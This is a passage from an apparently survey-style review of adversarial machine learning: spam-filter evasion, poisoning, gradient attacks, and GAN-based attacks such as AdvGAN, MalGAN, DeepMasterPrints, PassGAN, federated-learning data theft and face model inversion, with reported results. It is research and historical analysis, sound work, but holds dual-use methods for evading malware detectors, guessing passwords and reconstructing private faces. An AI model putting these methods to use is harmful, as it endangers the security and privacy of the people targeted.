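$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the email that the spammer sends in place of $x$. An email that only just looks legitimate becomes suspicious if many likely spam emails would turn into it.

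Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The table gives the number of spam emails that got through:

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

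The adversary-aware filter did so well partly because it was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method. Its predictions would have been wrong for a spammer who added a few more words than necessary. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that neither side would have such complete knowledge in practice.

They also let the two sides take turns for many rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Innocent words that the spammer adds become common in spam, so the next filter counts them as signs of spam. The spammer then stops using them, and they soon look innocent again. This is much like the cycling between a GAN's generator and discriminator, and it appeared in print ten years before GANs.

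Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test emails to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with the spam email and a legitimate email that gets through, and treats every difference between them as a change to the spam. The attack then has two steps, which repeat until neither helps:

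1. The attacker undoes the changes one at a time, and leaves each one undone if the email still gets through.
2. The attacker tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single different one.

Lowd and Meek proved that, if every change counts equally, the result never needs more than twice the smallest possible number of changes. If an email with fewer than half as many changes could also get through, its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current email combined, so the second step would still find an improvement. The attacker doesn't need to work out the whole filter, and Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision may be computationally infeasible.

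Lowd and Meek tried the attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 test emails. Against a maximum entropy filter, another kind of linear classifier, the median attack changed 12 words and took about 10,000 test emails. More than half of the successful attacks changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). They expected that an attacker who knew more about spam could succeed with far fewer test emails.

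A GAN's generator also learns from a classifier, but it uses the classifier's gradient, while Lowd and Meek's attacker learns only whether an email arrived.

### Categories of attack and min–max training

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, moved from spam filters to learning systems in general. They treated the learning algorithm itself as a possible target and classified attacks on it and defences against them. Biggio and Roli, whose own threat model extends this taxonomy, explain that it covered attacks during training as well as attacks on a finished model. Barreno and colleagues called the first kind "causative" and the second "exploratory", but they are more commonly known as poisoning and evasion.

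Researchers were already demonstrating poisoning by then. In 2006, Newsome and others misled a program that generated signatures for recognising malware. In 2009, Rubinstein and others fed bogus traffic to a system that learned what normal activity on a computer network looks like, so that it would overlook real intrusions. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) extended poisoning to a more complex and widely used type of classifier. As Xi (2021) explains in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision*, they started with a mislabelled training example and followed a gradient to find the version that did the most damage.

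Privacy attacks also predate GANs. Biggio and Roli cite papers from 2005 onwards on hill-climbing attacks, which use a biometric system's outputs to reconstruct its stored face or fingerprint data. Xi writes that research on privacy leaks is older than adversarial machine learning and has mostly remained a separate field.

The third premise is therefore false for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Some narrower categories are more recent, such as backdoors in deep networks, which Gu and others described in 2017 with a network that misread a stop sign when it had a sticker on it. But backdoors are a form of poisoning and don't require a GAN. GANs did give attackers some new methods within existing categories, such as training a generator to disguise malware.

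The min–max form of adversarial training is also older than GANs. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, wanted to stop classifiers from relying too much on any single feature. They imagined an opponent who deletes features from each example, and trained the classifier against the worst deletions:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\text{deletions}} \text{loss}(w, \; x_i \text{ after deletion}, \; y_i).$$

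Suppose two filters give a spam email a score of 3. One gives "winner" a weight of 3 and ignores every other word, while the other gives six words a weight of 0.5 each. By deleting one word, the spammer can lower the score to 0 under the first filter but only to 2.5 under the second. Globerson and Roweis applied the method to spam and to handwritten digits. Their objective has the same form as the one Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training eleven years later, with deleted features in place of slightly altered pixels.

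If an attacker can slightly change every feature given to a linear classifier, the largest change they can cause in the score grows with the size of the weights. Training against the worst case therefore has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and others with proving an equivalence of this kind for linear support vector machines in 2009. GANs and the study of attacks both use minimax games, but neither needed to get them from the other, because they were already well established in game theory and optimisation.

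The field also had a name before 2014. Barreno and colleagues listed "adversarial learning" among the keywords of a 2010 article that applied their taxonomy to the SpamBayes filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph and colleagues described an emerging field and defined it as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent".

### Gradient attacks in 2013

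Many researchers knew by 2010 that attackers could evade linear classifiers, but some hoped that non-linear ones would be safer. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. When the detector used a non-linear support vector machine, their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this, but suspected that the non-linearity protected the detector.

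Biggio and others, with Šrndić and Laskov among them, then designed an attack for non-linear classifiers. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score $f$, where a high score means "malicious", to solve

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and $d_{\max}$ is the limit on that change. The attack worked against non-linear support vector machines and neural networks, and also on images of handwritten digits. Attacks prepared on a substitute classifier usually worked against the real one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

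Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year from a different starting point. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected that only large changes to the object or its background would alter a network's output.

The two groups' methods reflect their different aims. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the change, which is a good way to measure how sensitive a network is. Biggio and colleagues fixed the amount of change and made the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. A real attacker would probably prefer the second approach, because an email or file that only just gets past a filter might be blocked after a small update.

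Neither project started from GANs, since both came out before the GAN preprint of June 2014.

### Biggio and Roli's correction

By 2017, many papers on deep networks treated 2014 as the year in which research on attacks began. Biggio and Roli call this the "primary misconception" about the field and date its first work to 2004. (They also mention an even earlier attack, in which Matsumoto and others fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.) Besides the attacks themselves, they point to defences and methods for testing security from the same period. They also list events that show an organised community:

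- a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
- a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed from it in 2010;
- a 2013 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science;
- AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth edition in 2017.

They reject the idea that the field began with the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, which became widely known in 2014. They don't discuss GANs, but their evidence even more clearly refutes the idea that GANs founded the field, because GANs appeared after those adversarial examples.

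Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because Biggio worked on several of the early attacks. But the publication dates don't depend on their judgement, and others give a similar history. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with the 2004 paper, calls the work of Dalvi and colleagues pioneering. Xi writes that people first observed attacks on learning systems in cybersecurity. Goodfellow gave Biggio and Roli feedback on their timeline, and they cite one of his talks to support their point that the two discoveries of 2013 started from different premises.

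Biggio and Roli complain that researchers who studied deep networks after 2014 often rediscovered things that security researchers already knew, such as the use of substitute classifiers and repeated gradient steps. If so, much of the later work grew out of the surprise that image classifiers could fail on pictures that looked normal, rather than out of GANs or the spam-filter papers. The second premise is false as a claim about origins, but it would be just as wrong to claim that all current research descends from the work of 2004.

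### The case for some influence

The best argument for a real connection is that Goodfellow worked on adversarial examples both before and after the GAN paper, so ideas could easily have passed from one project to another. However, the clearest written evidence suggests that they went from adversarial examples to GANs. The published GAN paper already discusses adversarial examples, and Manning's *Adversarial examples*, a chapter in a textbook on GANs, describes its subject as one that "precedes GANs and has an interwoven history".

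GANs do not seem necessary to explain Goodfellow's early work on adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on adversarial examples in 2013, and the fast gradient sign method came from an analysis of linear models. Biggio and Roli trace the basic idea back to the 2004 filter, which Dalvi and colleagues adapted to simulated attacks.

The shared vocabulary is a weaker argument. "Adversarial learning" meant learning in the presence of an attacker for at least nine years before GANs. It became an umbrella term when people began to include opponents that a designer creates for training. Goodfellow used it this way in his 2018 abstract and in a 2019 ICLR talk of the same name. Teachers did too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning with a focus on GANs*, Rigaki defines the subject as learning in the face of adversaries, where two entities each have a cost function. Her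 lecture covers attacks on models first and then GANs.

Rigaki's definition covers both subjects and is useful for comparing their mathematics, but it can mislead anyone who reads it as history. A student who first hears of attacks on machine learning in a lecture on GANs may well assume that GANs gave rise to the study of those attacks, although Rigaki notes that the security of machine learning is "not a new thing but revived".

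GANs may still have contributed to that revival. In 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on adversarial examples and related defences from the previous two years. The same year, Google Brain organised a NIPS competition in which teams built attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. GANs could explain this timing, but it could be explained equally well by the striking discovery of adversarial examples itself, or by companies starting to use deep networks in products where errors could be dangerous. Xi gives the last explanation, with self-driving cars as an example.

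Counting papers can't separate these explanations because all three developments happened at about the same time, but citations are more informative. If GANs had drawn many researchers into the study of attacks, their papers would probably cite GANs as a source of ideas. Biggio and Roli's bibliography offers a small test. It lists 125 works, none of them about GANs, and more than 50 of the works appeared before 2014. Goodfellow co-wrote four of the 125, including the two early papers on adversarial examples, so his influence on the field is clear even in a history that leaves out GANs.

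One bibliography is a poor sample, especially when two security researchers chose it to make a point about the years before 2014. A better test would be to collect many papers on attacks, separate those about images from those about spam, malware and poisoning, and compare how often each group cites GANs and adversarial examples. If GANs made attacks in general more popular, research on poisoning and malware should show their influence too. If adversarial examples were the cause, the growth should be concentrated in work on images, at least at first.

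The first premise is the most plausible of the three. GANs made it common to train one network against another, and adversarial losses spread to image-to-image translation, imitation learning and language models. GANs probably also made the idea of an opponent more familiar to researchers who had never worked on security. But most uses of adversarial losses have nothing to do with security, so their popularity need not have led anyone to study attacks.

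Xi describes ideas "converging from different communities", including cybersecurity, computer vision and theoretical machine learning. This fits the record better than the view that the study of attacks grew out of GANs. Security researchers contributed threat models and experience with real opponents, while deep learning researchers contributed large networks and the discovery that these failed in a surprising way. GANs added a technique that both attackers and defenders could use.

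## Generators used to fool classifiers and guess passwords

A GAN's generator learns from whatever network supplies its gradient. This is normally the discriminator, so the generator learns to imitate the training data. An attacker can replace the discriminator with the classifier they want to fool, or use both, so that the generator learns to produce inputs the classifier gets wrong.

Attacks such as projected gradient descent search for a separate change to every image. A generator learns a single function that proposes a change $G(x)$ for any image $x$. If $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants and $\text{loss}_f$ is the loss of the target classifier $f$, training looks for

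$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}_f(x + G(x),\, t)\right].$$

Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each attack afterwards takes a single pass through the generator. Including a discriminator in training pushes the altered inputs to look like real data. However, the attacker has to collect training data and train a generator for the target. The attack on any particular image may also be weaker than one found by a search on that image alone, because the same generator has to work for every image. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats such a generator as an approximation to the best possible attack.

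A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradient, but can instead use the gradient of a surrogate, a network trained to reproduce the target's outputs. The surrogate has to match the target on the generator's samples, which may look quite different from ordinary data.

### Altered images

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept the discriminator and added the target classifier beside it. The generator in their method, AdvGAN, minimises the average of

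$$\text{loss}_f(x+G(x),\, t) + \alpha \log(1 - D(x+G(x))) + \beta \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

The first term is small when the classifier returns the label $t$. The second is small when the discriminator $D$ classifies the altered image as a real one of the original class. The third penalises changes larger than $c$. Training requires the classifier's parameters, but the finished generator runs without them. Xiao and colleagues call this a "semi-whitebox" setting.

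AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for a slower attack that optimises each image. These times exclude training the generator. AdvGAN's speed matters mainly in comparison with the slower attack, since the fast gradient sign method is already quick.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time with its discriminator and 91.1% without it. It isn't obvious why training for realism should also make the attack more successful, and the comparison covers only handwritten digits.

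Xiao and colleagues also altered 100 photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel, and all of them fooled a large image classifier. When people compared each altered photograph with the original, they picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But changes this small are hard to see whichever method produces them, so the test is weak evidence that the discriminator helped.

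For black-box attacks, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate on the target's answers. In one version they trained it once, on ordinary images. In the other they kept querying the target about the generator's latest images and updated the surrogate along with the generator. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Target | Surrogate trained once | Surrogate updated during the attack |
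|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3 | 81.8 |

The surrogate for the digits had the same design as model C, which probably explains why the version without updates did so well there. In the other cases, updating the surrogate made a large difference.

AdvGAN did much worse against classifiers defended by adversarial training. It succeeded 6% to 19% of the time on MNIST and 14% to 29% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the examples for all three attacks were prepared against undefended models, without knowledge of the defence.

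Xiao and colleagues also entered a public contest to attack a robust MNIST classifier. Their attack placed first among black-box attacks by reducing the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%, so it still failed on more than nine images in ten. With access to the classifier's parameters, AdvGAN lowered the accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% for projected gradient descent.

*AdvGAN++* (2019) reports higher success rates with a generator that takes a network's internal features as input instead of the image. AutoAttack, now the usual test of robustness, still searches for a change to each image separately. Someone testing a defence wants the most damaging change and can usually wait for it, so a generator's speed matters less.

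### Malware detectors

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, attacked malware detectors. They described each program by 160 binary features, each indicating whether it calls a particular operating system function. They assumed the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can get its verdict on any sample, but doesn't know the detector's type or parameters.

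MalGAN replaces the usual discriminator, which judges realism, with a surrogate that learns to predict how the detector will classify harmless software and the generator's output. The generator takes a malware sample's features and random noise, and learns to lower the surrogate's estimate that the sample is malicious. The generator can only change features from 0 to 1, because removing a function call could break the malware. The noise lets it produce several altered versions of the same sample.

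Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and attacked six kinds of detector. The detectors caught 92% to 96% of the original malware in the test set but at most 0.2% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the detector trained on different samples, the detectors still caught at most 2.1% of the altered versions.

Hu and Tan compared MalGAN with a gradient method by Grosse and others that changes one feature at a time. They applied this method to a surrogate model trained to copy a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees. The random forest still caught 91% of the altered test samples, partly because the surrogate was trained on ordinary software and copied the detector poorly on altered samples. Retraining the surrogate on altered samples lowered detection to 46% on the training data but only to 90% on the test data. Hu and Tan think MalGAN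 succeeded because its generator can learn more complex changes.

MalGAN also needs many verdicts from the detector it targets. When the target was a random forest, detection approached zero after about 40 passes through the training data. If each pass covered all of the roughly 32,000 malware samples set aside for training, the attacker needed about 1.3 million verdicts. Someone with their own copy of an antivirus product might collect that many unnoticed, but an online service could limit or flag the requests.

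Hu and Tan then retrained the detector on MalGAN's output, and it caught every altered sample. Training MalGAN for one more pass brought detection back to zero. They repeated this ten times with the same result, much like the contest between spammer and filter that Dalvi and colleagues had simulated in 2004.

### From features to working software

Hu and Tan tested lists of 160 numbers and reported no test with working malware rebuilt from them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why this matters by distinguishing the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier works on, from the problem space, which contains the actual objects. An attacker can move easily between the two with images, because each pixel can be set independently, but there is usually no way to compute a working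 program from a list of features.

An attacker who wants to add one feature may have to add others. A new function call, for example, may need parameters and imported code. If $\varphi$ extracts the features, the altered software $z'$ has

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $x$ is the original list, $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ contains the side effects. Suppose a detector blocks anything with a score above 0, a sample scores 2.0, and the planned change would lower its score to −0.5. If the side effects raise the score by 0.8, the real sample scores 0.3 and the detector blocks it. The attacker generally can't calculate the side effects in advance.

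The altered software must also meet requirements that its features don't capture. It has to do what it did before, look plausible to a human analyst and survive processing such as the removal of unused code. MalGAN's rule against removing features helps preserve what the software does, but it doesn't help with the other two requirements.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the features is necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack with a real object. It is sufficient if the attacker can also produce every allowed combination of features by making a valid change to the object. MalGAN's attack on the features succeeded against the detectors it targeted, so its near-zero detection rates are best read as the most the same attack could achieve with real malware.

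However, the gap is not a reliable defence. Pierazzi and colleagues also built evasive Android apps by adding parts of harmless apps to malicious ones. In experiments with 170,000 apps, the modified apps evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. The researchers assumed full knowledge of the detector and used a search instead of a GAN, so their result shows that the threat is practical but does not establish whether MalGAN is a practical way to carry it out.

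Some later GANs avoid the 160-number summary. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes several successors to MalGAN, including GAPGAN, which attacks detectors that examine a file's bytes. Working on bytes mostly avoids the problem of turning features back into a file, but the altered file still has to run.

### Fingerprints that match many people

In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) used a GAN to make fingerprints that a matching system accepts as belonging to many different people. Their attack assumes a small sensor, like those on many phones, that captures only part of a finger. Because people don't place a finger the same way each time, the phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if a new reading matches any of them. Partial prints are less distinctive than whole ones, and each stored print gives an impostor another chance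 to match.

Roy and others had already found "MasterPrints", fingerprints that match many people, but their synthetic MasterPrints were lists of points where ridges end or split. An attacker needs a complete image to make a fake finger.

Bontrager and colleagues first trained a Wasserstein GAN on real fingerprints, without involving any matcher. They then left the generator unchanged and searched for values of its 100 random inputs that produced prints matching many people. The search program generated a print from each candidate set of inputs, counted how many people's stored prints the matcher accepted as a match, and chose new candidates similar to the best ones. This requires only the matcher's decisions, not a gradient or a surrogate model. The generator restricts the search to images that look like fingerprints.

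They used 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, with half the people for the search and half for testing. The matcher was VeriFinger, a commercial product. Its security setting is the false match rate, the probability that it wrongly accepts a pair of prints from different fingers. The table gives the percentage of people matched:

| False match rate | One earlier MasterPrint | Five earlier MasterPrints, tried in turn | One DeepMasterPrint |
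|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 30.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

Bontrager and colleagues consider the 0.1% setting realistic and doubt that any system uses 1%. At 0.1%, an ordinary print with 12 chances to match would succeed against about 1.2% of people if the chances were independent, far below the new method's 22.5%. At the strictest setting, the new method did worse than a single earlier MasterPrint.

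The attack was less effective against matchers not used in the search. At the 0.1% setting, a print from the same generator matched 2.8% of people on Bozorth3, an older open-source system, and 3.6% on Innovatrics, a newer commercial one. A print from a second generator, trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.1% on Bozorth3 but only 0.8% on Innovatrics. An attacker who can't test against the target matcher therefore can't count on much success.

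All of these tests used stored images, not phones. A real attacker would also have to make a physical copy that the sensor accepts. The attack relies on sensors that read only part of the finger, so a sensor that reads the whole finger would remove that weakness.

Even before the search, the generated prints produced false matches twice as often as real ones. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the generator makes common features too often. This would be a fault in a generator meant to reproduce the variety of real fingerprints, but it helps the attack.

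They also point out that other kinds of image generator would work if the images were good enough. A diffusion model could replace the GAN, for example, but it would generate images more slowly, which would matter because the search has to produce many of them.

### Guessing passwords

*PassGAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and colleagues, 2017) trained a GAN on leaked passwords and used its output as guesses. Unlike the other three attacks, PassGAN uses no feedback from a target system, either during training or in a later search. Its discriminator only compares generated passwords with real ones, so PassGAN is an ordinary GAN with a harmful use.

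Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can hash guesses and look for matches. The usual tools, HashCat and John the Ripper, apply hand-written rules to known passwords, such as joining words or replacing letters with digits. Other guessers learn from data. A Markov model uses the frequencies of short character sequences, a probabilistic grammar learns common password structures, and FLA, published in 2016, is a neural network that predicts one character at a time.

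Hitaj and colleagues trained every guesser on passwords of up to 10 characters from a leak at the website RockYou. They tested them on about 2 million other RockYou passwords, none of which had appeared in the training data. The last column gives the number of different guesses PassGAN needed to find at least as many passwords as each rival:

| Guesser | Different guesses | Share of passwords found | Different guesses PassGAN needed |
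|---|---|---|---|
| HashCat, Best64 rules | 0.36 billion | 31.8% | 5.1 billion |
| HashCat, gen2 rules | 1 billion | 30.2% | 4.8 billion |
| John the Ripper, SpiderLab rules | 1 billion | 23.3% | 1.4 billion |
| Markov model | 0.49 billion | 26.9% | 2.5 billion |
| Probabilistic grammar | 1 billion | 24.6% | 2.1 billion |
| FLA | 0.75 billion | 33.0% | 6.0 billion |

With about 7 billion different guesses, PassGAN found 34.2% of the passwords, more than any rival. But with 0.36 billion different guesses, about as many as the Best64 rules made, it found only 15.1%, less than half as many as the rules found. PassGAN also found 21.9% of the passwords in a separate LinkedIn leak.

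Hitaj and colleagues argue that the total number of matches matters more than the number of guesses, because an attacker can generate guesses in advance and store them cheaply. But the attacker still has to test each guess, and some hash functions are deliberately slow. Comparing totals also favours PassGAN, because Hitaj and colleagues set a probability limit for FLA, which could have generated more guesses without it.

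They better support using PassGAN together with other tools. After the Best64 rules had run, PassGAN found 51% more RockYou passwords and 73% more LinkedIn passwords. Some of this gain must come from making about twenty times as many additional guesses. But PassGAN also learned patterns that FLA missed. It found "pookypooky" after roughly 100 million guesses, while FLA would have needed an estimated $10^{29}$.

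PassGAN attracted wide press coverage in 2023, when the company Home Security Heroes tested it on 15.6 million common passwords. The company found that PassGAN could crack 51% of them in less than a minute and 81% in less than a month, according to ZDNET's *How an AI tool could crack your passwords in seconds*. IBTimes UK's *PassGAN AI can crack passwords in seconds, should we panic?* reports that Dan Goodin, security editor of the news site Ars Technica, called PassGAN "mostly hype", and that Jeremi Gosney, an engineer at Yahoo, told Goodin that conventional tools achieve similar results.

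In the original experiments, hand-written rules found more passwords than PassGAN with the same number of guesses, which supports the rebuttal. Cracking times also depend heavily on the attacker's hardware and on how the website hashed its passwords, so they are little use for judging a guesser unless other guessers are timed under the same conditions.

GANs have since fallen behind at guessing passwords, partly because passwords are text. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) attributes PassGAN's unstable training to the last step of its generator, which turns scores into probabilities for each character and can make the gradient vanish. Models that predict the next character don't need a gradient from a second network.

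In 2023, Rando and others introduced PassGPT, which uses the same design as the language model GPT-2 but learns from leaked passwords. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) reports that PassGPT recovered 41.9% of the passwords in a test set, compared with 23.3% for the best GANs.

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because researchers have used different datasets, password lengths and numbers of guesses. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) therefore reimplemented six guessers and tested them under the same conditions on eight real leaks. The six included PassGAN and PLR-GAN, an improved version that adjusts its guesses towards passwords it has already found. Models that generate one character or piece of text at a time, such as FLA and PassGPT, consistently beat both the other generative models and the traditional tools. They were the only ones that remained effective on longer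 passwords and more complex patterns.

Corrias and colleagues found that different models guess different passwords, and that a combination beats the best single model. A weaker guesser can therefore be useful if it finds passwords that the others miss. The language models that overtook PassGAN used an existing approach, since FLA was already predicting passwords one character at a time a year before PassGAN appeared.

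## Attacks on training data: reconstruction, membership inference and poisoning

PassGAN was trained on passwords that had already leaked, but attackers can use GANs to extract data that never left its owner, such as the photographs on a phone or the patient records used to train a hospital's model. GANs can also leak their own training data, and attackers can plant hidden behaviour in a generator or use one to corrupt another model.

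### Imitating another participant's data

Several hospitals may want to train one classifier without sharing their patients' records. In collaborative learning, also called federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the parameters. The server combines these changes and sends back the updated model.

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, found that a dishonest participant can use the shared model as a discriminator. Suppose the victim has images of 3s and 1s, while the attacker has only 1s and wants to know what the victim's 3s look like. The attacker repeats these steps:

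1. The attacker downloads the shared model, which the victim has been training to recognise 3s.
2. The attacker trains a generator to make images that this model classifies as 3s.
3. The attacker gives the generated images a false label, "c", and trains the model on them together with the real 1s.
4. The attacker uploads the resulting changes like any other participant.

The false label makes the attack stronger. Because the shared model now has to distinguish real 3s from the generator's imitations, it learns finer details of real 3s in the victim's next round of training, and the generator can then learn those details too. The generated images were noticeably clearer than when the attacker did not tamper with the shared model.

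With two participants, the attack produced recognisable digits even when each side exchanged only 10% of the parameters. In a larger test, 40 honest participants each had photographs of a different person. The attacker had no photographs but produced a good likeness of the person in the victim's pictures. The evidence is a set of generated images printed beside real ones, with no measured success rate.

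Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, object that the attack recovers the general appearance of a class, not anyone's actual data. All 9s look alike, and in the face test every image in a class shows the same person, so a typical member of the class resembles all the training images. When the classifier labels faces by gender, the attack produces a generic female face, which doesn't reveal whether a particular woman's photograph was in the data. The attack also assumes that one participant holds all the data for a class, and Melis and colleagues know of no real system where this is true. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the objection that there is no evidence that the attack recovers training images.

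Hitaj and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that the reconstructed face is not a copy of any training photograph and that whether it violates privacy depends on the context. An attacker may learn nothing from a generic medical record, but if every generated patient has cancer, the attacker learns what kind of records the victim holds. The two groups therefore mostly agree about what the attack recovers. When each class is one person, recovering a typical image instead of a training image gives that person little protection, because the attacker still learns what they look like. For most other models, the attack reveals little about individuals.

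An attacker also has less influence in a larger group. If the server averages the changes from 100 participants, the false label has only a hundredth of the weight. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) therefore put the attacker in control of the server, which receives each participant's changes separately. Their discriminator estimates whether an image is real, which class it belongs to and which participant it came from. They report recovering images from a chosen participant, using the same collections of digits and faces as Hitaj and colleagues. The server can do this while following the training rules. Encryption that reveals only the combined changes would block the attack but would also stop the server from checking whether each participant's contribution is useful.

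Some of the clearest leaks of training data don't require a GAN. Melis and colleagues used only the parameter changes to test whether a specific record of the places someone had visited was in another participant's data. They found every record that was there, and 99% of their positive answers were correct.

### Reconstructing faces from a finished model

In a model inversion attack on face recognition, someone who has obtained the trained model tries to work out what the people it recognises look like. The obvious method starts from an arbitrary image and follows the gradient until the model classifies the image as the chosen person with high confidence. On a deep network, this usually produces a meaningless pattern that the model still confidently classifies as that person, much like an adversarial example.

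Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, used a GAN to restrict the search to realistic faces. They first trained a Wasserstein GAN on public photographs of other people. The attack then leaves the generator $G$ unchanged and searches for the list of random inputs $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C_y(G(z)).$$

The first term favours images that the discriminator $D$ scores as realistic. In the second, $C_y$ is the probability that the target model assigns to person $y$. The attack needs the target model's parameters to compute the gradient.

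The target models had learned to recognise 1,000 people from 30,000 photographs. To score the attack, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate evaluation classifier on the same people and counted how often it recognised the right person in a reconstruction. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The table gives the results in percent:

| Target model | Older method, first guess correct | GAN-based method, first guess correct | GAN-based method, among first five guesses |
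|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| ResNet-152 | 0 | 44 | 72 |
| face.evoLVe | 0 | 46 | 76 |

The more advanced face-recognition models were easier to invert. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because an accurate model must learn a strong connection between a person's features and their name, and the attack exploits that connection.

They also gave the attacker a photograph with the centre of the face blocked out, which raised accuracy to between 78% and 82%. However, a network that filled in the gap using only public data scored 34%, so part of the attack's success in this test came from the visible part of the photograph and not from the target model.

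*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) made the method more practical by using a ready-made generator, StyleGAN2. For each person targeted, the attack starts with 2,000 random faces, keeps the 200 that the target model scores as the closest matches, and improves those by following the gradient. It then crops each result in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 images that still score highest, because an image that scored well by accident usually scores lower when cropped.

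They also replaced the logarithmic loss. Once the target model gives the chosen person a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that loss with respect to the person's score is only 0.01 in magnitude, so an image can stop improving while it still has the wrong features. Their alternative, a distance measure from hyperbolic geometry, keeps the gradient large for longer. In one test, it raised attack accuracy from 76% to 94%.

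In a direct comparison on FaceScrub, a collection of actors' faces, the new attack reached 88.5% and the method by Zhang and colleagues reached 13.1%. Some of this difference came from the better generator, but another attack that used the same StyleGAN2 model reached only 61.6%, so the search method also mattered. Generating 200 images took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

The attack still depends on public data that resemble the private data. When Struppek and colleagues used a generator trained on faces in works of art, accuracy fell to 73–80% on FaceScrub. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it fell from 73–83% to 31–40%.

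Many later attacks use StyleGAN2. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes one that searches the generator's intermediate features to produce a wider range of faces. It also describes work showing that a fixed generator may rarely produce anything close to the private images.

A related attack starts from a face embedding, the list of numbers that a recognition system computes from a photograph to compare it with others. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tested four ways of turning embeddings back into faces. For embeddings from two standard face-recognition models, other recognition systems accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions as the right person, depending on the method. One of the four methods uses a diffusion model, so GANs are no longer essential for reconstructing faces.

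### What counts as a successful reconstruction

Attack accuracy depends on the evaluation classifier, which may recognise a face that people would not. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens often, because researchers train the evaluation classifier on the same private images and for the same task as the target model. Adversarial examples transfer between similar models, so an image that fools the target may fool the evaluation classifier too.

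They collected reconstructions from the attack by Struppek and colleagues that did not look like the intended person. The usual evaluation classifier accepted 89% of them. For comparison, they randomly paired the same names with photographs of unrelated people, and the classifier accepted only 0.9%. With a second evaluation classifier of a different design, the figures were 74% and 0.2%.

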